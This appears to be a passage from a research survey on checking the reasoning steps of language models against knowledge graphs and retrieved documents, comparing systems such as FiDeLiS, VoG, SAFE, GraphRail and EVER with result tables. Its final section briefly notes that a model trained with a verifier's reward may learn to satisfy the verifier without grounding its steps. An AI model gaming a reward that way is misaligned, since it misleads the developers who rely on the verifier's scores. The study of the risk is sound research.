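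Chain-of-Relations had a much smaller advantage on QALD-10, a set of 333 questions based on Wikidata. With GPT-4.1-mini, Chain-of-Relations had a grounded rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.3% for Plan-on-Graph. With another model, Plan-on-Graph was slightly ahead. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to Wikidata having fewer entities without readable names.

### How FiDeLiS selects and checks a step

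FiDeLiS also searches hop by hop, but it narrows the candidates before the model sees them and uses stricter questions to decide when to stop. The model first writes a plan and a list of keywords. It also turns the question into a statement with a gap, so "What do Jamaican people speak?" becomes "Jamaican people speak …".

A program then compares the keywords with the names of entities and relations in the graph. It gives each possible step (r, e) a score:

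S(r, e) = S₀(r, e) + α × max S₀(r′, e′)

S₀ is the relation's similarity to the question plus the entity's similarity to the question, and the maximum is over all possible next steps (r′, e′). Sui and colleagues set α to 0.3. The second term can raise the score of a step that looks unpromising by itself. In the search for Justin Bieber's brother, for instance, the step to his father might score low, but the father's link to another son would raise that score.

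The model selects steps from the highest-scoring candidates and keeps the best four paths at a time. For the local check of whether each step follows from the path so far, the model in practice has to judge whether the new fact is a sensible continuation. Taken literally, the check would be too strict, because a new fact rarely follows from earlier ones. For example, the fact that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's father implies nothing about whom Jeremy married.

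The global check fills the gap in the statement with the last entity on the path, and the model decides whether the path proves the result. In the paper's example, the question is who the ex-wife of Justin Bieber's father is. The path goes from Justin to Jeremy, then through "married to" to Erin Wagner. Strictly speaking, these facts don't show that Erin Wagner is the ex-wife of Justin's father, because the "married to" triple doesn't indicate that the marriage ended. If the model accepts the conclusion anyway, the path is valid but the inference goes beyond it.

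A better stopping rule can prevent errors that checking whether each link is in the graph would miss. One question asks for the form of government in the country that uses the Iranian rial. Think-on-Graph went from the currency to Iran and from Iran to "Islamic republic", but then followed another link back to Iran and gave "Iran" as the answer. Every link it followed was in the graph. FiDeLiS stopped one step earlier and answered with theocracy, unitary state and Islamic republic.

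### What the FiDeLiS ablations compare

Sui and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FiDeLiS to measure how those parts affect accuracy. The table shows their results with GPT-3.5, in percent, along with their figures for GPT-3.5 without a graph. CR-LT is a set of 200 questions about obscure entities, which models are less likely to know from training.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ | CR-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
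| Full FiDeLiS | 79.3 | 63.1 | 67.3 |
| Without planning | 76.2 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Without the deductive verifier | 74.1 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| With a simple similarity search for candidates | 72.4 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| Without beam search | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.9 |
| Chain of thought, no graph | 57.4 | 43.2 | 37.4 |

In an ablation by Sui and colleagues, the version without the deductive verifier scored five or six points lower on WebQSP and CWQ. That version may still have used a different verifier, because its scores, 74.13% and 57.23%, match those from a separate comparison in which they replaced their checks with Think-on-Graph's sufficiency check. If so, the ablation measures the benefit of the deductive check over the sufficiency check, and the benefit of having any check remains unknown.

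The prompts for the two checks are very similar. The sufficiency check tests whether a path is enough to answer the question, while the deductive check tests whether a specific statement follows from the path. Naming the proposed answer may make a mismatch easier to notice, such as "Iran" given as a form of government. Using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop scored 73.5% on WebQSP and 54.8% on CWQ, slightly worse than the sufficiency check.

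The deductive checks also brought path lengths closer to those of the reference paths.

| System | WebQSP | CWQ | CR-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference paths | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| FiDeLiS | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Think-on-Graph | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

These lengths probably count entities instead of hops, since no WebQSP question needs more than two hops. Think-on-Graph's paths were longer than the reference paths on all three sets. FiDeLiS's paths were closer in length, but they were shorter than the reference paths on CWQ, so FiDeLiS may sometimes stop too early. A path of the right length can still contain the wrong steps, so the averages are only indirect evidence that the checks work.

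None of these results measures whether verification leads to fewer steps that the graph does not support. FiDeLiS draws its candidates from the graph with or without the verifier, so removing the verifier should not introduce invented links. Sui and colleagues report a validity ratio only for RoG's unchecked plans.

The verifier can't recover a step that the candidate search missed. On CWQ, FiDeLiS retrieved 73% of the reference steps at the first hop, 69% at the second and 63% on paths longer than three hops, compared with 59%, 52% and 47% for a simple similarity search. Better retrieval improved accuracy by about as much as the better check did.

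### Revising a plan after each retrieval

FiDeLiS does not change its plan when the graph differs from what the model expected. *VoG* (Verify-on-Graph), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), retrieves facts according to a plan, compares the plan with what it finds, and revises the plan if the two don't match.

According to a summary of *VoG* on the website Paper Notes, each step of the plan includes a prediction of what the search will find. In a plan for finding Justin Bieber's brother, for example, the prediction for the first search might be a parent. If the search returns a birthplace instead, the verifier signals a mismatch, and the model rewrites the rest of the plan. The verifier is a language model, with a smaller trained classifier as a second check.

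When the model revises the plan, VoG can show it only the latest facts, add the relations available at the next step, or include the whole plan and everything found so far. It chooses among these options with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that mostly repeats choices that have worked well but sometimes tries less familiar ones. After each revision, the algorithm receives a score based on how well the new plan fits the evidence and how much alternative plans agree. The score does not depend on whether the final answer is correct, so a consistent but mistaken plan could still score well.

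The summary gives these ablation results for GPT-3.5, in percent.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VoG | 83.2 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Only the latest facts as context | 80.6 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Without verification and revision | 72.1 | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Verification and revision together added 13 points to VoG's score on CWQ and 11 on WebQSP, about twice the effect of the deductive checks in FiDeLiS. But the version without them had to follow its first plan even after the search returned something unexpected. On WebQSP and CWQ, though not on WebQuestions, that version scored lower than Sun and colleagues' published results for Think-on-Graph with ChatGPT. Think-on-Graph has no fixed plan to correct, so much of VoG's improvement on those two sets may come from being able to revise its plan. Isolating the verifier's effect would require comparing VoG with a version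 that makes the same number of revisions but triggers them at random.

VoG beat Plan-on-Graph on CWQ by 7.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but by only 2.6 points with GPT-4. On WebQSP, the margins were 8.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. A more capable model may write better initial plans, leaving fewer mistakes for the verifier to find.

### Answering from memory before checking the graph

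In *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order of retrieval and answering. Their system divides a question into parts, has a model answer each part from memory, and then searches the graph for evidence to correct the answer. They argue that models often rely too heavily on retrieved facts, even when the facts are only loosely related to the question.

The planning stage also addresses early pruning. To find the country that borders France and contains an airport serving the Dutch city of Nijmegen, a hop-by-hop system might start with France's neighbours and discard Germany before it looks for airports. The new system finds the neighbours and the countries with a suitable airport separately, then keeps the countries that appear in both sets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model writes these plans, after training on 74,802 examples that GPT-4o derived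 from formal database queries.

The illustration of this question also shows that a false intermediate answer can remain after the model consults the graph. The model first answers "Russia" when asked which countries contain an airport serving Nijmegen. After consulting the graph, it changes this to "Germany and Russia". The model drops Russia only because it is not on the list of France's neighbours, which leaves the correct final answer, Germany.

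The system also keeps an answer that the model gave from memory, and uses it if the model judges that the retrieved facts don't fit the question. This could preserve correct answers when the graph is incomplete or the search goes wrong, but the final answer can then contain claims that the graph does not support.

Shi and colleagues report gains of 7.3 points on WebQSP and 10.1 on CWQ with GPT-3.5. Their small trained planner also did better than both GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the same role. These results concern answer accuracy, not grounding.

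### Fixed rules before a model's judgement

The systems described so far rely on a language model for most of their checks. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules first. Its medical system, BAR, estimates whether a patient leaving hospital will later be diagnosed with a particular disease for the first time. It starts from the patient's diagnosis codes and searches a medical knowledge graph for links to that disease.

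Before any search, BAR scores how well other sources support each link. The score is 0.4 times a measure of how many curated databases contain the link, plus 0.6 times the link's similarity to the three closest abstracts from a collection of medical papers. BAR discards links that score below 0.3 and records the sources of the rest. Similarity is an imperfect measure of support, since an abstract reporting no connection between a drug and a disease may still closely resemble a claim that they are connected.

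At each step, the language model states a hypothesis and the evidence it expects to find, then selects links from the search results. Fixed rules check that each link exists, has enough support, meets a minimum quality score and does not repeat a fact already selected. If the links pass, the model judges whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If either stage fails, BAR adds nothing to the evidence, and the model can rewrite the rest of its plan.

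Because of this order, the model can't override a missing link or a low support score. The model also can't write the prediction directly, because a separate network calculates the patient's risk from the hospital record and the accepted links. An unsupported sentence in the model's plan can therefore affect the result only by influencing which links the model selects.

BAR also searches more for patients whose risk is more uncertain. It first predicts the risk from the hospital record alone, and its uncertainty is highest when that prediction is close to 50%. The search budget is 2 + 10u, where u is the prediction's rank by uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical case has a budget of 7, and the most uncertain cases have 12. If the evidence is still too weak when the search ends, BAR returns the original prediction with no citations.

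The researchers tested BAR on two collections of hospital records, covering eight diseases and three time periods. They report that BAR made better predictions than the comparison methods, and a judge rated a larger share of its citations as relevant. The rating matters because the fixed rules can't establish whether a well-supported link is relevant to a given patient.

### Searching without a separate verifier

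Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Search-on-Graph* that a simpler system may work just as well if the model that reasons about the question also chooses where to search. They object that in Think-on-Graph, FiDeLiS and similar methods, separate components often choose links by criteria that have little to do with the reasoning. They say Think-on-Graph compares candidate relations with the original question but ignores how the search reached the current entity. It may then discard a necessary relation because its name doesn't resemble the question.

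Search-on-Graph gives one language model a single function, which returns the links attached to an entity. To find the capital of Vincent van Gogh's birth country, the model looks up Van Gogh and chooses the link "place of birth", which leads to Zundert. It then follows "contained by" to the Netherlands and "capital" to Amsterdam. At each step, the model's input includes the question, its earlier searches and the available links. The model follows one path at a time and chooses when to stop.

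Some entities, such as countries, have thousands of links. For these, the function first returns only the relation names. The model picks the relations it needs and calls the function again to get the entities.

Search-on-Graph had the best results on five of six question sets, and it improved on earlier methods by more than 11% on the sets based on Wikidata. This is evidence that high accuracy does not require a separate verifier or a beam search. It is weaker evidence against verification itself, because Search-on-Graph also differed from the earlier systems in its search function, its prompts and the information available to the model.

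The model still gets feedback from the graph after every step. If it looks for a "country of birth" relation and the graph has none, it can immediately choose another route. As with GCR, though, the model can misread the facts or add others from memory in its final answer.

### Graph access, wider search or verification

How much graph access helps depends on what the model already knows. On CR-LT, which asks about obscure entities, FiDeLiS without beam search was 24 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 without a graph. On WebQSP, the same version gained only three points, and beam search added another 19. The small gain may partly reflect WebQSP's questions, which mostly concern well-known entities and which a model can often answer from memory. But it also suggests that following a single path was often unreliable, even with the graph and a verifier.

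Search-on-Graph did well even though it followed only one path. Its model had access to an entity's links and the whole search history, whereas GPT-3.5 in FiDeLiS chose from a shortlist that often lacked the right step. Searching several paths at once may partly compensate for a poor shortlist or a weak model.

The evidence for verification is less clear. FiDeLiS gained five or six points on WebQSP and CWQ, probably because of a better check, and VoG gained 11 to 13 points from checking and revising together. Both gains were measured with GPT-3.5, and stronger models may benefit less. When Sui and colleagues switched to GPT-4-turbo, FiDeLiS's lead over Think-on-Graph fell from 5.5 points to 3.0 on CWQ, although it stayed at 4.9 on CR-LT. Verification may still be useful for unfamiliar subjects even when a model needs little help with common ones.

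All of these gains are in answer accuracy. Liu and colleagues' comparison is the most direct measurement of grounding for the systems discussed here, and it shows large differences in how often systems answer from the graph. But they reported their ablations only as accuracy scores. Going back after a wrong turn added three points to the hit rate on CWQ, but it is unknown whether it also reduced the number of answers from memory.

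## Experiments that check steps against retrieved documents

A model that follows links in a graph can choose a bad link but can't invent one. A verifier has more unsupported steps to catch when the model reads documents, because the model can then write any claim. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B search for answers to 82 multi-hop questions. Annotators compared 181 of its steps with the evidence it had retrieved up to that point and found that the evidence did not support 59% of them.

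SAFE, the Seoul National University system described earlier, provides the most controlled test of whether checking such steps helps, because it gives the same models the same passages and changes only the checker.

### What SAFE's verifier checks

One of SAFE's test questions is which film's director died earlier, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*. A valid step would be "According to Passage 4, Chester Withey directed *Her Honor, the Governor*", which corresponds to the triple (*Her Honor, the Governor*, director, Chester Withey). Each step may take one fact from one passage, draw one conclusion from earlier steps, or give the final answer, but it may not combine these.

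The verifier sorts faulty steps into four categories.

| Category | What is wrong with the step |
|---|---|
| Procedural | It repeats an earlier step, concerns something irrelevant, makes no progress, or continues after the answer is clear |
| Attribution | The passages contradict it or don't support it, it skips a necessary link, or it overlooks information that the passages contain |
| Logical | Its conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps |
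| Final answer | The answer does not match the reasoning |

The verifier looks for procedural faults first and reports only the first fault it finds. If a step is irrelevant or repetitive, the verifier never compares it with the passages.

For the question about the two films, the generator began with the date of Withey's death. The date was correct and a passage supported it, but nothing had yet connected Withey to either film. The verifier's diagnosis identified this missing link, and its guidance was to find the film's director in Passage 4. The generator did so and eventually named the right film. When the generator checked its own steps, it accepted the opening step and answered "Chester Withey", a director instead of a film.

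The verifier also gives guidance after a correct step, naming the next thing to find or compare. It therefore acts partly as a planner.

### Accuracy with and without the verifier

Kwon and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of the three Wikipedia sets. Each question came with ten passages, including all those needed to answer it. In one condition, the generator worked without a verifier. In another, it judged and revised its own steps. In the third, a separately trained verifier judged the steps, with up to three retries for each. The table shows average accuracy in percent. A language model scored each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

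| Generator | No verifier | Self-checking | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 74.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

SAFE improved accuracy for every generator. The average gain was largest on MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%, and smallest on HotpotQA, where it rose from 85.5% to 90.3%. This fits the expectation that checking helps more when questions need more steps, although accuracy on HotpotQA also had less room to improve.

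The judge, gpt-oss-120b, could have favoured SAFE because it had also written the verifier's training examples. But when Kwon and colleagues rescored the answers with Llama 3.3 70B, SAFE's average lead over the condition without a verifier was larger, at almost 12 points.

All three conditions used the same passages and the same rule of one step at a time, so neither can explain the gain. The experiment therefore doesn't compare SAFE with a model that writes its whole chain of thought freely in one go.

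### Why self-checking did worse

Researchers had doubts about self-checking before SAFE. According to Kwon and colleagues, Huang and co-authors reported in 2023 that language models often struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback on what is right, and Tyen and co-authors found in 2024 that the main difficulty was locating the mistake. Both studies tested models that are now old, but the small models in the SAFE experiment had the same problem.

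One question asks for the 1900 population of the second-largest city in the home state of the musician who recorded *Oh Yeah*. The musician is Charles Mingus, the state is Arizona, and the passages identify Tucson as its second-largest city, with 7,531 residents in 1900. The generator misread the passage and named Phoenix. Its self-check repeated the mistake and added an instruction to find the population of Phoenix. The passages didn't contain that number, and the self-check's suggestion to use "external sources" led the generator to give an unsupported answer of 10,611.

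In the main results, self-checking reduced accuracy by 3 to 6 points for four of the five generators. It raised accuracy for the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, from 66.6% to 74.3%, but this gain may not be real. Llama's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.2% when the second judge scored the answers, and by about 10 points in a smaller test on 300 questions. If the lower figures are right, the average for self-checking is closer to 72% than to 75%.

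Here too, whether self-checking appears to help depends on the measure. For Qwen3 8B, it raised exact match from 47.1% to 54.5% but lowered judged accuracy from 80.6% to 77.5%. It probably brought the wording of some answers closer to the reference without making more of them correct.

The results for Qwen3 8B suggest that a verifier does not have to be a different model from the generator. SAFE's verifier is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 8B. Accuracy fell by 3 points when the original model checked its own steps and rose by almost 6 when the fine-tuned copy checked them. The fine-tuning, on about 11,500 examples, seems to have mattered more than using a different model. Having the original Qwen3 8B check Gemma's steps would show whether a different model helps without that fine-tuning.

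### Catching errors or helping to solve the question

The results show that SAFE's verifier leads to more correct answers. Kwon and colleagues measured only the answers, so the results don't show whether the verifier also leaves fewer unsupported steps. It had accepted most of the steps in the finished paths, but its own judgments aren't an independent measure of grounding.

A verifier could also raise accuracy by guiding the generator to the solution. In one example, the generator placed Lake Eden in New York because a passage mentioned a place there called Eden. The verifier flagged the mismatch and instructed the generator to state that Lake Eden is in Alberta, Canada. This feedback removed an ungrounded step but also supplied the correct fact.

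Kwon and colleagues tested which part of the feedback mattered by giving the generator only the diagnosis or only the guidance. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| Feedback | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 77.8 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| Diagnosis only | 81.9 | 77.9 | 84.3 |
| Guidance only | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Both | 86.2 | 85.4 | 86.3 |

Telling the model what was wrong produced between half and two thirds of the full gain, so error detection does seem to help. But giving it guidance without identifying the error produced nearly all of the gain.

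The five generators' accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 80.7% without a verifier, but only from 84.3% to 86.3% with SAFE. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains come from verification and not from the qualities of a particular generator. One would also expect the narrower range if the verifier were doing much of the solving, since the verifier's ability would then limit all five generators.

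The verifier's training makes this more plausible. Its examples came from the same three question sets as the test. gpt-oss-120b wrote correct solutions, then inserted errors and added a diagnosis and guidance for each. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the solutions followed one of five standard plans, such as finding each film's director, looking up a fact about each director, and comparing the two facts. A verifier trained on these solutions may have learned to answer this kind of question as well as to recognise a bad step.

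When the smaller gpt-oss-20b was the teacher that wrote the examples, accuracy on 300 questions was 2 to 5 points lower, but still 3 to 12 points higher than without a verifier. Adding another 848 examples targeting mistakes that the first version of the verifier had handled badly, such as confusing similar names, raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average and by 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Procedural faults made up 64.1% of the errors the verifier flagged, so at most about 36% concerned missing support from the source. Some of the steps with procedural faults may also have lacked support, but the verifier didn't check them for it. Kwon and colleagues also trained versions of the verifier that each left out one error category. Leaving out attribution errors, the category closest to grounding, lowered accuracy by only 1.8 to 2.6 points for the three generators tested. That is a modest share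 of the total gain, although the verifier might still have caught some unsupported steps under another label.

A stricter experiment would have the trained verifier answer the questions alone, or train the generators on the same examples. If either came close to 85%, most of SAFE's benefit would come from the ability to solve the questions. People would then need to judge the accepted steps to show whether the reasoning was also better grounded.

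### Smaller gains for stronger models

Kwon and colleagues also tried SAFE with two commercial models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini. They used 100 questions from each set, so each percentage point in the table represents one question.

| Generator and condition | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no verifier | 94 | 90 | 71 | 85.0 |
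| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, self-checking | 91 | 86 | 71 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, SAFE | 94 | 94 | 76 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no verifier | 85 | 93 | 82 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, self-checking | 92 | 87 | 74 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, SAFE | 97 | 93 | 80 | 90.0 |

The average gain of about 3 points is nine or ten questions out of 300, which could partly be chance. For GPT-5.4 mini, the entire gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA. Self-checking also raised accuracy on that dataset, so part of the improvement may come from feedback of any kind. On MuSiQue, where the smaller models had benefited most, GPT-5.4 mini got two fewer questions right with SAFE.

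Even so, the 8-billion-parameter verifier did not limit the stronger models to its usual 84% to 86%. Either they did not follow some of its incorrect feedback, or it intervened less often. Neither model was near the frontier in 2026, and the trend from the weakest generator to the strongest suggests that a frontier model would gain less on questions like these.

### Live feedback from GraphRail

GraphRail compares triples from the question, the documents and the reasoning. It gives an agent much less help than SAFE does. After each turn, it chooses a message from a fixed set and adds it to the next document the agent receives. The message may recommend looking for more evidence, using evidence the agent already has, or reconsidering a claim, but the agent can ignore it. Because the messages follow templates, GraphRail has less opportunity than SAFE to pass on a solution.

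Jeon and colleagues tested this feedback with Search-R1, ReSearch and ReAct on 500 questions from each set. Search-R1 and ReSearch are trained to search while they reason, and ReAct is an older method that alternates between written thoughts, actions and observations. The table gives exact match in percent when GraphRail uses the largest of its three triple extractors.

| Agent | HotpotQA: without | HotpotQA: with | 2WikiMultihopQA: without | 2WikiMultihopQA: with | MuSiQue: without | MuSiQue: with |
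|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 46.4 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| ReSearch | 56.4 | 55.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| ReAct | 42.0 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The clearest improvement was for Search-R1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the feedback added about 38 correct answers. The smallest extractor, with half a billion parameters, did almost as well there, at 46.2%. ReSearch improved on the same dataset, but its results on the other two datasets depended on which extractor GraphRail used.

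ReAct's scores fell by 1.4 to 3 points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA with all three extractors. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the format of its output. Search-R1 and ReSearch write their claims and plans in one continuous passage, followed by a free-form search query, so they can revise the claims, plans and query together. ReAct receives the feedback mixed in with its retrieved evidence and has to translate it into an action with a fixed format. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. One way to do so would be to give ReAct the same messages in a separate field.

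False alarms could also have contributed. In the audit of finished runs, about a third of the ReAct runs that GraphRail flagged on HotpotQA were sound, compared with fewer than one in twenty on MuSiQue, the only dataset where ReAct improved. Advice to reconsider can spoil sound reasoning, though it does little harm when the reasoning is already wrong. The live system receives slightly more evidence than the audit did, so its rate of false alarms may differ.

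Like the SAFE experiment, this one measures answers rather than unsupported steps. Some of the gain for Search-R1 may come from extra searches rather than corrected claims, since several of GraphRail's messages are requests for more evidence. Jeon and colleagues do not separate the effects of the different messages.

### Correcting a finished draft

A system can let the model finish and then check the result. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-Based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind that uses Wikidata as its source. A language model writes a draft, compares each claim in the draft with relevant triples, and rewrites it. The model can repeat the whole procedure.

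An example from the paper shows how an early mistake complicates checking each step. The question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. ChatGPT wrote in its draft that Shevelev died in Moscow and that Moscow is the capital of the Central Federal District. On the first pass, the system corrected the place of death to Rome but left the second claim alone because it was true. The revised draft therefore implied that Rome was the capital of a Russian district, and the system needed a second pass to change the answer to Lazio.

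The system had checked each claim in the original draft separately, and the second was true. It became false only when the system corrected the claim before it. A step-wise verifier would have rejected "Moscow" before the model wrote anything about a capital, so earlier checking clearly saves work here. But the later check still reached the right answer.

With ChatGPT, the method raised exact match on HotpotQA from 24.5% for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning to 32.7%. Guan and colleagues used only 50 questions per set, so the gain is about four questions. On Mintaka, ChatGPT scored 53.1% both with and without the corrections. With Vicuna 13B, a small open model, the corrections slightly lowered exact match on HotpotQA. Most failures came from identifying the wrong entities or selecting the wrong triples, and the comparison itself was more reliable.

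### Checking each sentence or the finished text

In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) compared both kinds of checking by counting supported facts, which measures grounding more directly than answer accuracy does. Their system writes one sentence at a time. It picks out details such as dates, places and jobs, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and looks for evidence on the web. If the evidence contradicts a detail or doesn't mention it, the system rewrites the sentence before continuing. If the rewritten sentence still lacks support, the system marks it "not sure".

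The researchers had language models write biographies of 183 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and estimates the percentage that a reference source supports. RARR, one of the comparison methods, searches for evidence about a finished text and then edits it.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence and no checks | 36.8 | 40.3 | 71.8 |
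| RARR edits the finished text | 37.8 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
| EVER checks each sentence | 76.9 | 79.5 | 94.5 |
| Evidence before writing, no checks | 79.4 | 79.9 | 92.7 |
| Evidence before writing, plus EVER | 86.4 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

EVER beat RARR by 20 to 39 points, but the timing of the checks can explain only part of that. RARR changed the scores so little that its searching or editing must have worked badly on these texts. Giving the model evidence before it started writing, without any checks, did about as well as EVER's checks, which suggests most of the improvement came from access to the evidence. When the model already had evidence, checking each sentence added 7 points for the two Llama models and 3 for GPT-3.5.

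Chain-of-Verification is a closer comparison. In this method, a model drafts a text, answers its own questions about the draft, and revises it. Neither this method nor the version of EVER used here had access to outside evidence. With the same 65-billion-parameter Llama model, 71.4% of facts were supported with Chain-of-Verification, which checks a finished draft, and 72.9% with EVER, which checks each sentence. The Chain-of-Verification figure comes from a different paper, so the 1.5-point gap is too small to be meaningful.

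These scores also leave out how much the texts contain, so a system could raise them by deleting doubtful facts.

### Choosing among finished answers in medicine

A verifier can choose among several drafts instead of correcting one. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier called Med-TIV that reads a complete chain of medical reasoning. It can search medical abstracts and textbooks as often as needed before judging whether the chain contains an error.

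For each question, a generator writes up to 32 chains. The system discards those that Med-TIV rejects and picks the most common answer among the rest. In another version, every chain gets a vote weighted by Med-TIV's confidence in it. The table shows accuracy in percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Generator | One chain | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by Med-TIV | Vote among accepted chains |
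|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Comparing with a plain vote separates the gain from verification from the gain from writing many chains. For Qwen2.5 7B, voting added 5 points and Med-TIV another 9. For the other two generators, which started out better at these questions, Med-TIV added about 1 point. All three ended with nearly equal accuracy, as the generators did with SAFE.

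Searching the medical literature added little. In a separate test with Qwen2.5 7B, Med-TIV reached 70.5%, and a version that could not search reached 69.6%. With AlphaMed, searching also added about 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the verifier had learned in training.

Med-TIV also scored higher on MedQA (75.3%) than Med-PRM (70.0%), an earlier verifier that scores each step of a finished chain. Judging steps separately is therefore not always better than judging the whole chain, although the two verifiers also differ in their training and in how they search. Neither verifier repairs a chain, and an accepted chain can still contain an unsupported step, especially with Med-TIV, which learned from labels for whole chains.

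### Changing only when the check happens

A direct test of when to check would keep the verifier, source and number of attempts the same, change only whether the verifier gives its verdict after each step or at the end, and count the unsupported steps that remain. None of the experiments described here does all of this.

The closest comparison is an ablation in *RAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In this system, a model drafts a full chain of thought and then revises it using retrieved text. In one version, the model revises the steps in order, running a new search for each step that takes the earlier revisions into account. In the other, it searches with the original draft and revises all the steps at once. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that each version solved on the first attempt, on HumanEval and on a variant of it with stricter tests.

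| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no revision | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| Revision all at once | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| Revision step by step | 59.2 | 56.3 |

Revising the whole draft at once produced most of the improvement. Revising step by step added another 1.9 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems, and 1.4 points on the stricter version of the benchmark. This small difference may not come from the timing of the revisions, because the step-by-step version also ran more searches and used better queries. Both versions revised a full draft the model had already written.

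Research on mathematics has varied the frequency of checks more systematically. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a scoring model rate several unfinished solutions after every g steps and kept the best ones. The system checks every step when g is 1, and only finished solutions when g equals the length of the solution.

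The best interval between checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of three, was most accurate on a set of 500 problems when the system checked every third step, scoring about 4 points higher than when it checked every step. A smaller version of the model did best when the system checked every second step. Llama 3.2 3B, which had no special training in mathematics, did best when the system checked every step. SAFE's larger gains for weaker generators fit the same pattern.

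Chen and colleagues suggest that checking every step is often redundant. More than half the time, the score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. They defined a step as the text between blank lines, so many steps may have been too short to judge. These results may not carry over to factual questions, because the scoring model estimates how promising a solution looks, while checking a source can settle whether a particular claim has support.

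Problem difficulty also matters, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that scoring during the search works better than choosing among finished solutions on harder questions and with little computation, but worse on easier questions and with more computation. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that less frequent checks tended to do better on hard competition problems when computation was plentiful. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that there is still no rigorous theory of when each checking frequency works best, and proposes one.

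Step-wise checking against documents has an advantage that doesn't depend on timing, because it can compare a passage with just the part of the question that the current step concerns. For example, the passage with Chester Withey's date of death is needed to answer the question about the two films, but it doesn't have to mention either film. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested verifiers that filter retrieved passages by comparing each one with the whole question. They favoured passages about things named in the question, and they became worse at recognising useful evidence as the number of hops increased. On a later hop, one method separated useful passages from distractors with a score of 0.546, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it compared the passages with the relevant sub-question instead, the score rose to 0.840 and no longer depended on the number of hops.

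## Training models with rewards for grounded steps

The systems described so far check reasoning while the model is answering a question. A developer can instead use the verifier during training, reward the model for steps that the source supports, and then remove the verifier. If the training works, the model writes better-grounded paths in one go and needs no checks. But it may learn to satisfy the verifier without grounding its steps any better.

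### How an answer-only reward reinforces a lucky path

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that earn rewards. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same question several times. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every token in an above-average response more likely and every token in a below-average response less likely.

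Suppose a model is asked four times which US state JaMarcus Russell comes from, and only "Alabama" earns a reward. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model towards (+) or away from (−) the birthplace named in each response.

| Birthplace step | Answer | Answer-only reward | With a check on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | Alabama | +1 | +1 |
| Tampa | Alabama | +1 | 0 |
| Tampa | Florida | −1 | −1 |
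| Mobile | Mississippi | −1 | 0 |

With the answer-only reward, the second response, which was correct by luck, reinforces "Tampa" as much as the first reinforces "Mobile". The fourth response discourages "Mobile", although that step was right. These effects cancel out over the four responses, so the answer-only reward doesn't train the model to prefer the true birthplace, whereas a reward that checks the step does.

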